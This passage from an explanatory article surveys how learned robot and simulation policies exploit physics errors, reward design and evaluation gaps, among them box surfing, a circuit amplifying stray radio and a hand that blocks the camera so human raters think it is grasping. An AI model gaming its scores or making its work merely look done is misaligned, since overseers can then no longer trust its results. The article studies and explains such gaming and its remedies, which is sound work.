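where $f$ is the friction between the sliding box and the floor, and $m_p$ and $m_b$ are the masses of the player and the box. The box moves whenever $F$ is greater than $f$. The player might as well have been wearing a powerful fan.

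This shortcut causes little error while a player is on the floor, because a real walker would get a similar push from the floor. It produces unrealistic movement only when the player is standing on something that can slide, which the ramps made possible.

Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator. But according to the explanation they quote from OpenAI, it came from how the team let the players move, which is a design choice and not an error in MuJoCo's equations. Letting players push themselves only while touching the floor would presumably have stopped the surfing. Baker and colleagues left it in and counted it as the fifth stage. The hiders responded by locking the boxes, but this only partly worked because one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked every box.

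### Fleeing hiders and vanishing ramps

In early versions of the environment, the floor was infinite. The hiders learned to grab a movable wall, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run backwards. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders always won with a head start of 96 steps. The environment's developers put walls round the arena and added a penalty for going too far outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume the penalty was a backup in case the players got past the walls.

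The hiders could also force a ramp through a wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which put it out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues do not mention a fix for this. In a simpler arena, Baker and colleagues took points from either team for carrying an object outside, which would penalize the trick, but they do not say this was the reason for the rule.

Errors in simulated contact can also lower a policy's score, so a low score in a simulator may be as misleading as a high one. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for robot arms, examined failed attempts in which faulty contact had disturbed the objects. It replayed 21 such failures at putting a can in a basket, with one contact setting changed, and 19 succeeded. In a task that involved stacking three bowls, the same change rescued only 4 of 12 failures.

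### Tool use that did not need an error

One way to separate tool use from simulator exploits is to imagine the same game with the physics corrected. Forts would still block the view and ramps would still lead over walls, but agents could no longer surf on boxes or remove ramps from the arena. Running away behind a wall would still work on a large enough field, so it exploited a missing boundary rather than an error in the physics. The team fixed it by changing both the arena and the reward, which makes it a borderline case between a flawed environment and a flawed score.

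In one variation on the game, the hiders found an unexpected strategy that seems to have needed no physics error. The arena contained 50 pieces of food. For each piece the seekers collected, they earned 3 points and the hiders lost 3. Baker and colleagues expected the three hiders to build a large fort round the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the two seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and then fetched a box for the trap.

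The team varied the penalty for hiders that went near the walls. When it applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. Learning to do this took twice as much training as the original version. Without any penalty, the trap appeared in half the time, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers.

Baker and colleagues write that the trap was "completely surprising", although it followed the rules and any real player could copy it. Designers' surprise is therefore a poor guide to whether a behaviour relies on an error. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing, one of the exploits, was exciting to see, but the paper lists it among behaviours that future environments should prevent.

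### When a physical robot meets the wrong physics

A physical robot can climb onto a box, as ANYmal did, but it could not move the box by walking on top of it. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that running a policy that relies on an error in simulated physics can endanger the robot and people nearby.

The best-documented failures on legged robots involve errors much smaller than a missing law of motion. When the physical Minitaur fell down at once, after walking in a standard simulator, Tan and colleagues looked for the cause in the motors and the timing. They found three differences:

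- The simulator worked out each motor's push from where the joint would be at the end of the time step. A real controller knows only where the joint is now. With strong settings, the simulated motors stayed steady and the real ones could shake.
- A more realistic formula for the motors still made them too strong at high currents.
- Simulated commands took effect immediately and the sensors reported the result immediately. On the robot there was a delay, and policies that had learned without one often began to oscillate until they failed.

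The second error is easy to see in the formula for an ideal electric motor, which the team tried first:

$$\tau = K_t \cdot \frac{V - K_t\,\dot{q}}{R}$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $V$ the voltage supplied to the motor and $\dot{q}$ its rotational speed, while $K_t$ and $R$ are constants from the manufacturer. The fraction is the current, so in this formula the torque rises in proportion to the current without limit, whereas in a real motor it levels off. Controllers that worked in simulation with the ideal formula often left the physical Minitaur sinking to the floor or unable to lift its feet. Tan and colleagues replaced the linear relationship with one that flattens at high currents.

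To account for the delay, they sent a motor a very brief pulse, timed how long the resulting movement took to appear in the readings, and then delayed the simulated policy's readings by the same amount.

The Minitaur's first policy hardly counts as cheating. It trained in simulation with motors stronger and quicker than the robot's real ones, and it may have gained little from the difference. The case shows that a simulated walk can depend on an error and still look normal, whereas surfing on a box looks suspicious on video.

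*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) identifies motors as a dominant source of such errors and ground contact as another important one. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) adds that two-legged robots are especially sensitive, because a small error in the ground's stiffness or friction can change the timing of the gait and make an otherwise working policy fail.

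Robot arms give a clearer example of policies that exploit faulty contact physics. In *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), arms learned assembly tasks in simulation, such as putting a rod in a hole, and then tried them on real parts. Policies that grasped the part cleanly and inserted it directly transferred better than policies that exploited the simulator's contact physics. For the rod task, blurring the simulated camera data by about a millimetre at every step also helped. The policy then learned to aim again after a miss and to wiggle the rod when it was not fully in.

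In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a team working on a robotic fish guarded against an exploit before it could reach the hardware. When a simulated policy controlled the tail directly, it commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The simplified simulator also left out some of the ways in which water resists sudden movement. The team therefore restricted the policy to moderate swimming strokes, for which the simulator was reasonably accurate. They suggest that anything a simulator cannot penalise is "free reward" to a policy, which also fits Sims's twitching swimmers. They never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish, so it is unknown how badly it would have swum.

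### Randomising the simulated physics

Besides making the simulator more accurate, as Tan's team did, engineers can vary its physics during training, as the football robots' team did. With this second remedy, *dynamics randomisation*, training maximises

$$J_{\text{rand}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\bigl[J(\pi;\xi)\bigr]$$

where $\xi$ stands for one set of physical quantities, $p$ is the range from which the simulator draws them, and $J(\pi;\xi)$ is the policy's score when the physics has those values.

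Suppose that sliding on one hip scores 10 points if the floor's friction is between 0.78 and 0.82, and zero otherwise, while an ordinary walk scores 6 at any friction. In a simulator with friction fixed at 0.8, the slide scores higher. If friction varies evenly between 0.2 and 1.0, the slide works in only one episode out of twenty on average and its mean score falls to 0.5, well below the walk's. These scores are invented, but *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) used this range of friction for the half-cheetah. It also varied a mass from 1 to 15 kilograms and joint strength from 30 to 150 per cent. It then tested policies from one physics engine in another, which is a simple way to look for movements that depend on the quirks of a single simulator.

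Randomisation has helped on physical robots. A legged robot in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) moved shakily when its policy had learned without randomisation. The team traced this to small differences in leg length, motor position and centre of mass. They varied motor and ground friction, the shape and position of the feet, joint controller settings and sensor noise. The physical robot could then run on very slippery ground as well as on asphalt.

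*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) measured the benefit of randomising one quantity, the delay between sensing and acting. When trained without randomisation, policies for a four-legged robot failed if the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds still worked with a delay of 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the physical robot.

The same work advises against randomising everything. Training a policy on physical conditions that the robot will never encounter makes it too cautious and may not make it more robust. In the invented example, a faster walk that needs a friction of at least 0.4 would lose points in a quarter of the episodes, even if the robot will only work on asphalt. The work therefore recommends varying only the quantities that matter for the task and that the simulator gets badly wrong.

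Randomisation also cannot remove an error that is the same in every episode. The hide-and-seek arenas varied in the number of players, the number and shape of the boxes, and the positions of the walls. But in all of them a player could push itself along without touching the floor, so surfing remained worth learning. The variety even seems to have helped surfing emerge. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and fixed the team sizes, the boxes and the starting positions, the players learned only two strategies, neither of which was surfing.

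The varied obstacle courses that Heess's team used have the same limit, because a solution that exploits an error found in every course works on all of them.

### Practising inside a learned model

Engineers can train a neural network on recordings to predict what happens next, rather than write a simulator by hand, and a policy can then practise on the predictions. Researchers call such a network a *world model*. Ha and Schmidhuber used this method in 2018 to train the Doom policy that stopped fireballs from forming. One network compressed each picture from the game, and another predicted the next compressed picture.

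Dharna and colleagues quote the pair's explanation that the policy received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which is a little like letting a player read the game engine's memory. This made it easier for the policy to find movements that disturbed the predictions. According to the pair, a policy that looks good inside the model usually fails in the real game because it goes to situations unlike those in the recordings, and the predictions there are wrong.

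*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports the same weakness. It rebuilt a world model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D from 10,000 recorded moments. The rebuilt models made accurate predictions on recordings they had not trained on, but policies that practised inside them were useless. With the simplest kind of model, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes under what the paper calls "physics", which may not mean tests on a physical robot.

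The recordings contained no falls, so the network had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when it received the true events leading up to a fall, it predicted the fall within the next fifth of a second in at most 12 per cent of cases. The policies' imagined movements and commands were also about seven times as far from the recorded ones as those of a policy by the original model's developers.

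A policy that practised in the developers' own released model stayed much closer to the recordings, at 1.9 times the reference distance, but the model still failed to predict any of the policy's eight falls in the same kind of test. Good predictions on ordinary recordings are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to train in. Recordings of stumbles and falls would probably help, since they would cover some of the situations a half-trained policy gets into.

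### A circuit that turned into a radio

Training on hardware avoids simulator errors, but a search can still use something the engineers overlooked. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. According to Dharna and colleagues, the search opened and closed switches between components such as transistors on a physical board. Bird and Layzell had left out capacitors, which an oscillator would normally use to keep time, so that the search would have to find an unusual solution.

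The score rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm. One circuit earned an almost perfect score, but its output, viewed on an oscilloscope, fluctuated rapidly in frequency. The metal tracks on the board were acting as an antenna, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of generating a wave itself.

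In a simulator, the circuit probably couldn't have borrowed a signal from the computers across the room, since few engineers would think to include them. The scoring was also at fault, because it rewarded amplifying noise and checked whether the signal was steady over only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. The borrowed signal was steady enough for that long, much as a robot diving at its target could have scored well in a very short reward window. Checking for longer or switching off the computers might have revealed the borrowed signal.

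## Robot arms that found another way to succeed, or to look successful

Bird and Layzell's circuit scored well because their test did not check where the signal came from. Similarly, a simulated robot hand did well in 2017 because the people judging it could not see whether it was holding anything. Other robot arms have actually done what was asked, but by a method their designers had not shown them or had even tried to prevent.

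### A hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without writing a reward function. A person watches two video clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns from these choices to predict a reward, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn as much of it as possible. Leaving out an allowance for careless answers, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

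$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. The method suits movements that are easier to recognise than to describe. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

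The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Dharna and colleagues point out that people saw the scene from a single viewpoint. A camera picture shows an object's direction but not its distance, so a hand anywhere on the line between the camera and the object covers the object in the picture. The hand's apparent size is only a weak clue to its distance. If the object is a metre from the camera and the hand stops 10 cm short of it, the hand looks only about 11 per cent larger than it would at the object.

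People who cannot tell a real grasp from an apparent one will choose each about half the time, so the formula gives both the same reward. The apparent grasp is much easier to learn because the fingers don't have to hold anything. Asking for more choices from the same camera would not correct the mistake.

OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. More cameras would presumably have helped too. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* describes a different robot hand that used three cameras to work out an object's position.

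Dharna and colleagues write that a model can learn to "deceptively shape" what a person sees. This case can be explained without the intention that "deceptively" suggests. The picture was a poor measure of grasping, since a view from the side would have shown that the task was not done, and training favoured whatever looked successful in the picture.

### Arms with a disabled part

Lehman and colleagues describe two robot arms that reached their goals even though a seemingly essential part did not work. In the first experiment, Ecarlat's team used MAP-Elites, the search algorithm that filled the six-legged robot's grid of gaits, to find ways of moving a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could pick the box up and even throw it into a basket. The team then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to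 push the box about clumsily.

The search still found a way to grasp the box. With its fingers closed, the arm first pushed the box towards its own base. It then moved the gripper closer to the base and swept it fast across the table. The impact with the box forced the fingers apart, and they gripped it firmly enough for the arm to carry it to a wide range of positions.

The box did move to all those places. But the team had deliberately disabled the gripper by preventing the motor from opening the fingers, and had assumed that nothing else could open them. The arm in effect repaired the gripper, so the result no longer showed what an arm can do without a working gripper. The team's assumption resembles the earlier one that a robot with no foot on the ground could not be walking.

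Lehman and colleagues do not say whether this arm was simulated or physical. A simulator may hold a disabled joint in place with limited force, so a hard enough knock would move it. A real gripper might also give way, but it could jam or break instead.

The second arm was definitely simulated. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make an arm called OSCAR-6 reach a target point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. Watching the arm, they found that the change had disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, which swung the whole arm round a little. It repeated this until it reached the target.

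People can turn a swivel chair in much the same way without touching the floor, by twisting slowly in one direction and jerking back. This works because friction holds the chair still during the slow movement but not during the fast one. Without friction, the two movements would cancel out. Presumably something similar held the simulated arm in place.

The arm reached its target, though slowly. Simulator exploits usually make a task easier than it should be, but this error made the task harder. The evolved networks compensated so well that slow progress was the only sign of a fault. A team that looked only at the final success rate might never have noticed the dead motor.

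### Tipping a box against a wall

*Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (Zhou and Held, 2022) describes a better-measured case. An arm with a simple gripper that had two parallel fingers had to pick up large flat objects, such as a cereal box lying on its side. The box was too wide to grasp from above, so the gripper had to hold it by the edge with one finger underneath, but the surface below the box blocked that finger.

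*Extrinsic dexterity* means using something outside the hand, such as a wall or gravity, to do what the hand cannot do alone. Zhou and Held put the object in a bin and trained a policy in simulation. With the signs written out, the reward was

$$r = -50\,\Delta T - 2\,\Delta\theta - 200 \sum_{i=1}^{6} d_i$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the distance between the gripper and the target grasp, and $\Delta\theta$ is the difference in their angles. The last term uses six marker points on an imaginary gripper in the target position. If marker $i$ lies below the surface, $d_i$ is its depth. Otherwise $d_i$ is zero.

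The reward formula has no term for walls, but the target grasp moves with the box, so tipping up the edge of the box raises the markers out of the surface and immediately earns reward. Going by the weights, one marker a centimetre too low reduces the reward as much as 4 cm of distance from the target. Without this penalty for low markers, policies more often got stuck in a local optimum, for example lifting the box with the wrong finger and then failing to get it between the two fingers.

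In successful attempts, the gripper usually pushed the side of the box with its upper finger until the box tilted against the wall. Once the lower fingertip was underneath, the gripper let the box drop onto it and adjusted its position before closing. Sometimes it stood the box on its side instead and then grasped it.

The lower finger cannot scoop the box up against the wall and slide underneath, because this gripper's fingers cannot move in the way this requires. Policies that tried it during training usually got stuck, although it seems a more obvious choice than using the upper finger.

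In simulation, the policy reached a 100 per cent success rate within 4,000 episodes of 20 seconds each, or about 22 hours of simulated practice. When Zhou and Held removed the walls, the success rate was zero, and the policies pushed the object off the table.

They then ran the policy on a physical arm without further training, making ten attempts at each of ten test cases that differed in size, weight, friction and shape. The policy succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts when trained with randomised physics and in 33 per cent when trained without it. Both versions moved similarly, so randomisation seems to have made the method more reliable rather than produced a different one. The policy had trained only on boxes, but it also succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts with a bottle and with a food container that was tested both upright and upside down.

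The scoring was sound too. In simulation, an attempt counted as successful if the gripper ended up within 3 cm and 10 degrees of the target grasp. A policy might have met that standard without being able to lift anything, like the hand in front of the camera. So Zhou and Held closed the gripper at the end of a trained policy's successful attempts and found that it lifted the object every time. On the physical arm, they counted an attempt as successful only if the object left the surface.

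The researchers call the use of the wall emergent, which is fair because no reward term was specifically for using it. But it was hardly surprising. They chose a bin because it had walls, made sure the arm could reach the walls, and used a soft controller because they expected a lot of contact. They also knew of earlier work in which a robot with a specially designed tool turned objects against a wall. The robot learned in training which finger to use, when to let the box drop, and how to correct mistakes.

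Designers can also choose the trick themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Pushing and Grasping Objects from Ungraspable Poses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023) copied one from people, who slide a book to the edge of a table and grasp the part that sticks out. The policy they trained to do this beat a method that pushed objects to a wall. Trial and error can easily miss a method that people consider obvious. The same trick may have been available to Zhou and Held's policies when the walls were gone, but those policies pushed the object over the edge without ever grasping it.

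### Pushing where the demonstrations showed grasping

All these arms began with no knowledge of how a person would do the task. Many newer arms start from a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Engineers first train the model on large collections of images, text and robot recordings. They then train it to imitate demonstrations of a particular task, so the robot is likely to stay close to the movements it was shown.

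Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, found that a robot trained on demonstrations may stop using the demonstrated method when it is trained further. They trained a model, OpenVLA-OFT, to move a can to a place beside a pot, using a simulated robot with two arms. In all 1,000 demonstrations, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. The model learned to imitate these demonstrations, then practised the task by reinforcement learning. After that, it pushed the can to the pot without grasping it. Li and colleagues call this pushing shortcut "pushcut". The same thing happened when the robot had to place one object to the left or right of another.

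An earlier version of the paper, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), gives the success rates for all three tasks, measured in simulation on 100 arrangements that the model had not practised:

| Task | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Move a can beside a pot | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Place object A to the left of B | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Place object A to the right of B | 28.7% | 37.5% |

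The rates include every success, whether the robot pushed or grasped. Li and colleagues illustrate the pushing but do not count how often it occurred, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from pushing.

The reward was 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't. The learning algorithm makes eight attempts at the same arrangement and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

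Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. The commands in attempt $i$ become more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In an invented example, the robot tries to grasp the can in five of the eight attempts and succeeds once, and pushes it in the other three and succeeds twice. Each success then gets a value of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The grasping attempts average −0.36 and the pushing attempts 0.60, so the update makes pushing more likely. The reward for success is the same for either method, so the robot learns to push if pushing works more often. It may well do so, since the robot does not have to close its fingers accurately round the can or keep hold of it.

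The robot still has to push the can by chance before training can reinforce pushing. Li and colleagues made this more likely by raising the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks commands, from 1.0 to 1.6. A command that was 100 times less likely than the most likely one becomes only about 18 times less likely. They also dropped a common penalty for straying from the original model. Both changes encouraged new behaviour in general, though not pushing in particular. They don't trace how the first pushes arose, but a clumsy grasp that knocked the can towards the pot would have been enough.

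The demonstrations still mattered, even though the robot departed from them. In the 2025 version, models that had seen no demonstrations of five tasks never succeeded at any of them, before or after reinforcement learning. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the algorithm learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 7.3 to 25.4 per cent with 100 demonstrations per task, and from 28.2 to 50.4 per cent with 1,000. It seems the robot had to learn to grasp the can fairly well before it could discover that pushing was better.

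Li and colleagues also ran their models on two physical arms, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks. Reinforcement learning in simulation raised the average success rate from 17.5 to 38.5 per cent. But these were different tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell, so the evidence for pushing comes only from simulation. A real can might tip over or stick, depending on its friction with the table.

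*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) also shows that reinforcement learning can make pretrained robots more reliable. It reports 30 successes in 30 attempts on every task tested, after an average of 19 minutes of practice data from the robot. That is impressive, but a robot that fails once in 20 attempts on average would still have about a one in five chance of succeeding 30 times in a row on any one task.

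*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) describes a model whose average success rate on four tasks rose from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent after it practised with feedback from a world model. The team measured this on a physical robot, which is reassuring because policies can exploit a world model's errors. The largest gain was on a task with a cup, from 33.3 to 83.3 per cent, and the smallest was on one with a duck, where the success rate was already 95 per cent. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that a third model, which practised in a simulator with a reward only for success, learned to act more decisively and to recover from errors that would otherwise build up.

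None of these figures shows whether a robot switched to a new method, because a pushed can and a carried can count the same in a success rate. To find out, somebody has to watch the attempts or write a program that sorts them by method. So the cases of pushing that researchers have noticed may be a small sample of the new strategies in pretrained robots, or most of them.

### Judging by the whole scene

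The cases differ in what the score measured and in whether a designer who could see everything would call the task done.

| Case | Where it happened | What the score measured | Was the task done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the camera | Simulation | People's choices between clips from one viewpoint | No |
| Gripper that could not open | Not stated | The places the box reached | Yes, but it spoiled the experiment |
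| Arm without its main motor | Simulation | Reaching a point in mid-air | Yes, slowly |
| Box tipped against a wall | Simulation and a physical arm | Closeness to the target grasp; on the physical arm, lifting the object | Yes, in 78 of 100 physical attempts |
| Can pushed to the pot | Simulation | Completing the task | Yes, if only the final position matters |

The first row is the only clear failure, and extra depth information was enough to reveal it. An extra camera wouldn't settle the last row, because the robot clearly pushed the can, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the can is for. Pushing is fine if the can is empty and the table is clear. If the can is open and full, pushing might spill it, and if a cup is in the way, the cup will move too.

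The can-moving robot's reward depended only on the result, so the robot didn't have to pick up and carry the can, even though its designer might think "move" obviously meant that. The demonstrations did show the method, but they stopped directly influencing the robot once reinforcement learning began. An engineer who wants the robot to carry the can has to include that in the score, for instance by checking that the can leaves the table on its way to the pot.

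## How engineers rule out unwanted movements, and what it costs

To make an arm carry a can instead of pushing it, an engineer usually adds a reward or penalty term and adjusts the term's weight until the movement looks right. This worked for the ANYmal robot, which stopped waiting and sprinting after its team added a small penalty for stalling. Randomising the simulated physics also removes some exploits, but it doesn't remove movements that work just as well on a real robot. When these fixes fail, engineers can restrict the robot's movements more firmly, though this may also rule out useful ones.

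### A robot that rolled only with its hips locked

In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built TARS3D, a 25 cm tall robot modelled on TARS, the block-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. It has four legs side by side that swing at the hip and change length. In the film, TARS walks by moving its inner and outer legs alternately, and at high speed it spreads its legs like the spokes of a wheel and rolls. They derived both gaits from equations, and the physical robot performed them, rolling at about 0.51 metres per second.

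They then trained policies in simulation to look for other gaits. The reward was higher for progress in the desired direction and an upright body, and lower for energy use, large commands and pushing joints past their limits. The simulated robot learned a new walk in which the outer legs stepped and the inner legs mostly hovered for balance.

To get the robot to roll, Sripada and Warrier added a reward for rotation. The robot hopped and twisted like a frog when the reward for heading towards the goal dominated, and rocked on the spot when the reward for rotation did. Adjusting the reward never produced proper rolling.

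An invented example shows how every choice of weights can fail. Suppose each movement earns these points for progress and rotation:

| Movement | Progress | Rotation | Score with progress weight $w$ and rotation weight $1-w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog hop | 6 | 1 | $1 + 5w$ |
| Rocking on the spot | 0 | 6 | $6 - 6w$ |
| Half-learned roll | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Finished roll | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The finished roll scores highest at any weight, but training has to pass through the half-learned roll to reach it. The hop beats the half-learned roll whenever $w$ is above 0.2, and rocking beats it whenever $w$ is below about 0.67. At least one of them therefore scores higher than the half-learned roll at every weight, so changing the weight doesn't solve the problem. This may be what happened to TARS3D, although Sripada and Warrier did not test the explanation. If the formula still included the bonus for staying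 upright, that would also have counted against rolling, since a rolling robot spends much of its time upside down.

The pair solved the problem by locking the outer hip joints at 90 degrees, so that the legs already formed a wheel. With a reward for rotation, the simulated robot then rolled almost exactly as the equations predicted. They also mention shaping the reward to make the ground contacts alternate, so the lock may not fully explain the result.

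Locking a joint removes every movement that needs it, including movements nobody has thought of. This helped Sripada and Warrier because they already knew what a good roll looked like. It would be little use for finding a gait nobody had imagined, and it presumably ruled out the walk in which the outer legs step.

That walk was better suited to uneven ground. Training directly on random bumps consistently produced walking. A policy that had learned to roll on flat ground could handle bumps of up to 1 cm, succeeded about a quarter of the time at 1.25 to 1.5 cm, and failed above that.

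The frog hop failed as an attempt at rolling, but Sripada and Warrier list it among the new gaits they discovered. They have not run any of the learned gaits on the physical robot.

### Limits that set their own weights

A penalty reduces a robot's reward for a movement, but the robot may still make that movement if doing so brings enough reward elsewhere, whereas a constraint sets a limit. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) used only constraints to train Sony's Tachyon 3, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, to stand up from a random pose without damaging itself.

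The team wrote each rule as a function $g_m$, where $m$ is the number of the rule. For the rule against hitting the floor with the body, $g_m$ is −1 whenever the body touches the floor and 0 otherwise. The constraint is

$$G_m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t g_m(s_t, a_t)\right] \ge 0$$

Here $a_t$ is the robot's action at step $t$. The policy $\pi$ satisfies this rule only if the body never touches the floor.

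Training raises the sum $\sum_m \lambda_m G_m(\pi)$. The number $\lambda_m$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, is the weight of rule $m$. An engineer would normally choose such weights by hand, but here the algorithm adjusts them as it goes. In simplified form, with a small step size $\alpha$, the adjustment is

$$\lambda_m \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_m - \alpha\, G_m(\pi)\bigr)$$

If the robot breaks a rule, $G_m$ is negative and the weight rises. With a weight of 1, a step size of 0.1 and $G_m = -0.5$, the new weight is 1.05. If the robot satisfies the rule with room to spare, say $G_m = 0.2$, the weight drops to 0.98 and the other rules count for relatively more. A zero-tolerance rule, like the one about the floor, can't be satisfied with room to spare, so its weight never falls.

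Ishihara and colleagues used five kinds of rule:

- At the end of the attempt, each hip must be within 0.001 radians of its target angle and each knee within a millimetre of its target position.
- The robot must not fall over.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- No hip joint may turn faster than 2 radians per second.
- The body must be level at the end.

The target pose applies only at the end, so the robot can get up in any way the other rules allow. In simulation, a policy trained with just the first two rules stood up, while policies trained with five hand-written reward functions did not. Five attempts are a small sample, and the team does not claim that every reward function would fail.

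They then added the remaining rules one at a time. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs. A pose score of 1 would be perfect.

| Rules | Pose score | Floor contact | Fastest leg joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pose and no falling | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 rad/s |
| … and no floor contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 rad/s |
| … and a limit on hip speed | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 rad/s |
| … and a level body | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 rad/s |

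When the team added a rule against the body touching the floor, the top leg speed almost tripled. The robot was probably swinging its legs harder to keep its body up, which nothing prevented until the next rule. With constraints, engineers don't have to guess weights, but someone still has to think of each unwanted movement or notice it. Even with all five rules, the simulated body occasionally touched the floor.

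The physical Tachyon 3 stood up from all 19 starting poses that the team tried, with no further training.

A firm limit can rule out a useful movement, such as ANYmal's use of its knees to climb onto boxes. If a rule had allowed only the feet to touch anything, the rule's weight would have kept rising for as long as the robot used its knees. A limit on joint speed is sensible for standing up but would probably prevent a jump. Constraints also suit tasks with a clear end point better than open-ended ones. Ishihara and colleagues point out that a task like walking as fast as possible is hard to express as a limit, and suggest combining constraints with a reward for such tasks.

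### A second controller that takes over near a fall

While a policy is learning to satisfy a constraint, it keeps breaking it. That does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot may break. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained a physical Unitree A1 with a *recovery policy*, a second policy that takes over when the robot gets close to falling. It works like this:

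1. The learning policy controls the robot as long as its body is 20 to 30 cm above the ground, tilts by less than 15 degrees, and neither moves sideways nor rolls too fast.
2. If the robot leaves this range, the recovery policy takes over and tries to bring it to a balanced standstill.
3. A simplified model of the robot's physics predicts what would happen over the next 0.16 seconds if the learning policy took control again. The recovery policy hands back control only if the robot would stay within the range.
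4. The learning policy loses a point for every step on which the recovery policy is in charge, so it learns to avoid needing help.

In simulation, the method led to 48.6 per cent fewer falls on average than the alternatives. In one task the robot had to walk with its feet close together, like a model on a catwalk. It fell 335 times in 13,600 attempts, compared with 603 for an earlier method that uses a neural network to estimate how dangerous a situation is.

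Varying the settings on the catwalk task shows the cost of extra caution. The reward formula was the same each time.

| Setting | Falls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction before handing back control | 551 | 1,517 |
| Prediction over 0.16 seconds | 335 | 1,575 |
| Prediction over 0.32 seconds | 204 | 1,433 |
| Prediction over 0.16 seconds, with half the permitted sideways and rolling speed | 275 | 677 |

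Looking further ahead prevented many falls and reduced the reward only slightly. Halving the permitted speeds reduced the reward by more than half, because the recovery policy intervened twice as often and left the robot less chance to practise. The drop from 335 to 275 falls may be due to chance, since the number of falls varied widely between runs.

On the physical A1, the team used a hand-tuned controller for recovery, which worked better than a learned one. To save computing time, this controller kept control for one second instead of making a prediction. The robot did not fall during 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait or 29 minutes of learning the catwalk. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two diagonally opposite legs.

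A robot balancing on two legs is always close to a fall. The recovery controller controlled the robot for about 82 per cent of the steps early in that task and still for 67 per cent at the end. Switching to the recovery controller can also make the robot unstable. In simulation, the robot fell in 9.5 per cent of its attempts at pacing, a gait in which the legs on the same side move together. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the sudden change between the pacing gait and the recovery policy's gait, which made the robot wobble.

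This remedy rules out more movements than a termination height does, because the robot rarely gets as far as falling. It would prevent gliding on the hips, but also the front-leg walk that Cheng's team taught the same model of robot, since that walk requires the nose to point straight down. It also misses dangers that do not show up in the body's height, tilt or speed, such as an overheating motor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery policy sometimes fails to save the robot.

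### Learning from examples of movement

Rules against bad movements leave every other movement open, so examples of good movement narrow the choice much more. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues used a few seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd as their examples.

In this method, a second neural network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the recorded movements from the robot's. It looks at two successive moments and should output 1 for a recording and −1 for the robot. *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (2023) gives the formula that turns its output $D$ into a reward for style:

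$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\bigl[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\bigr]$$

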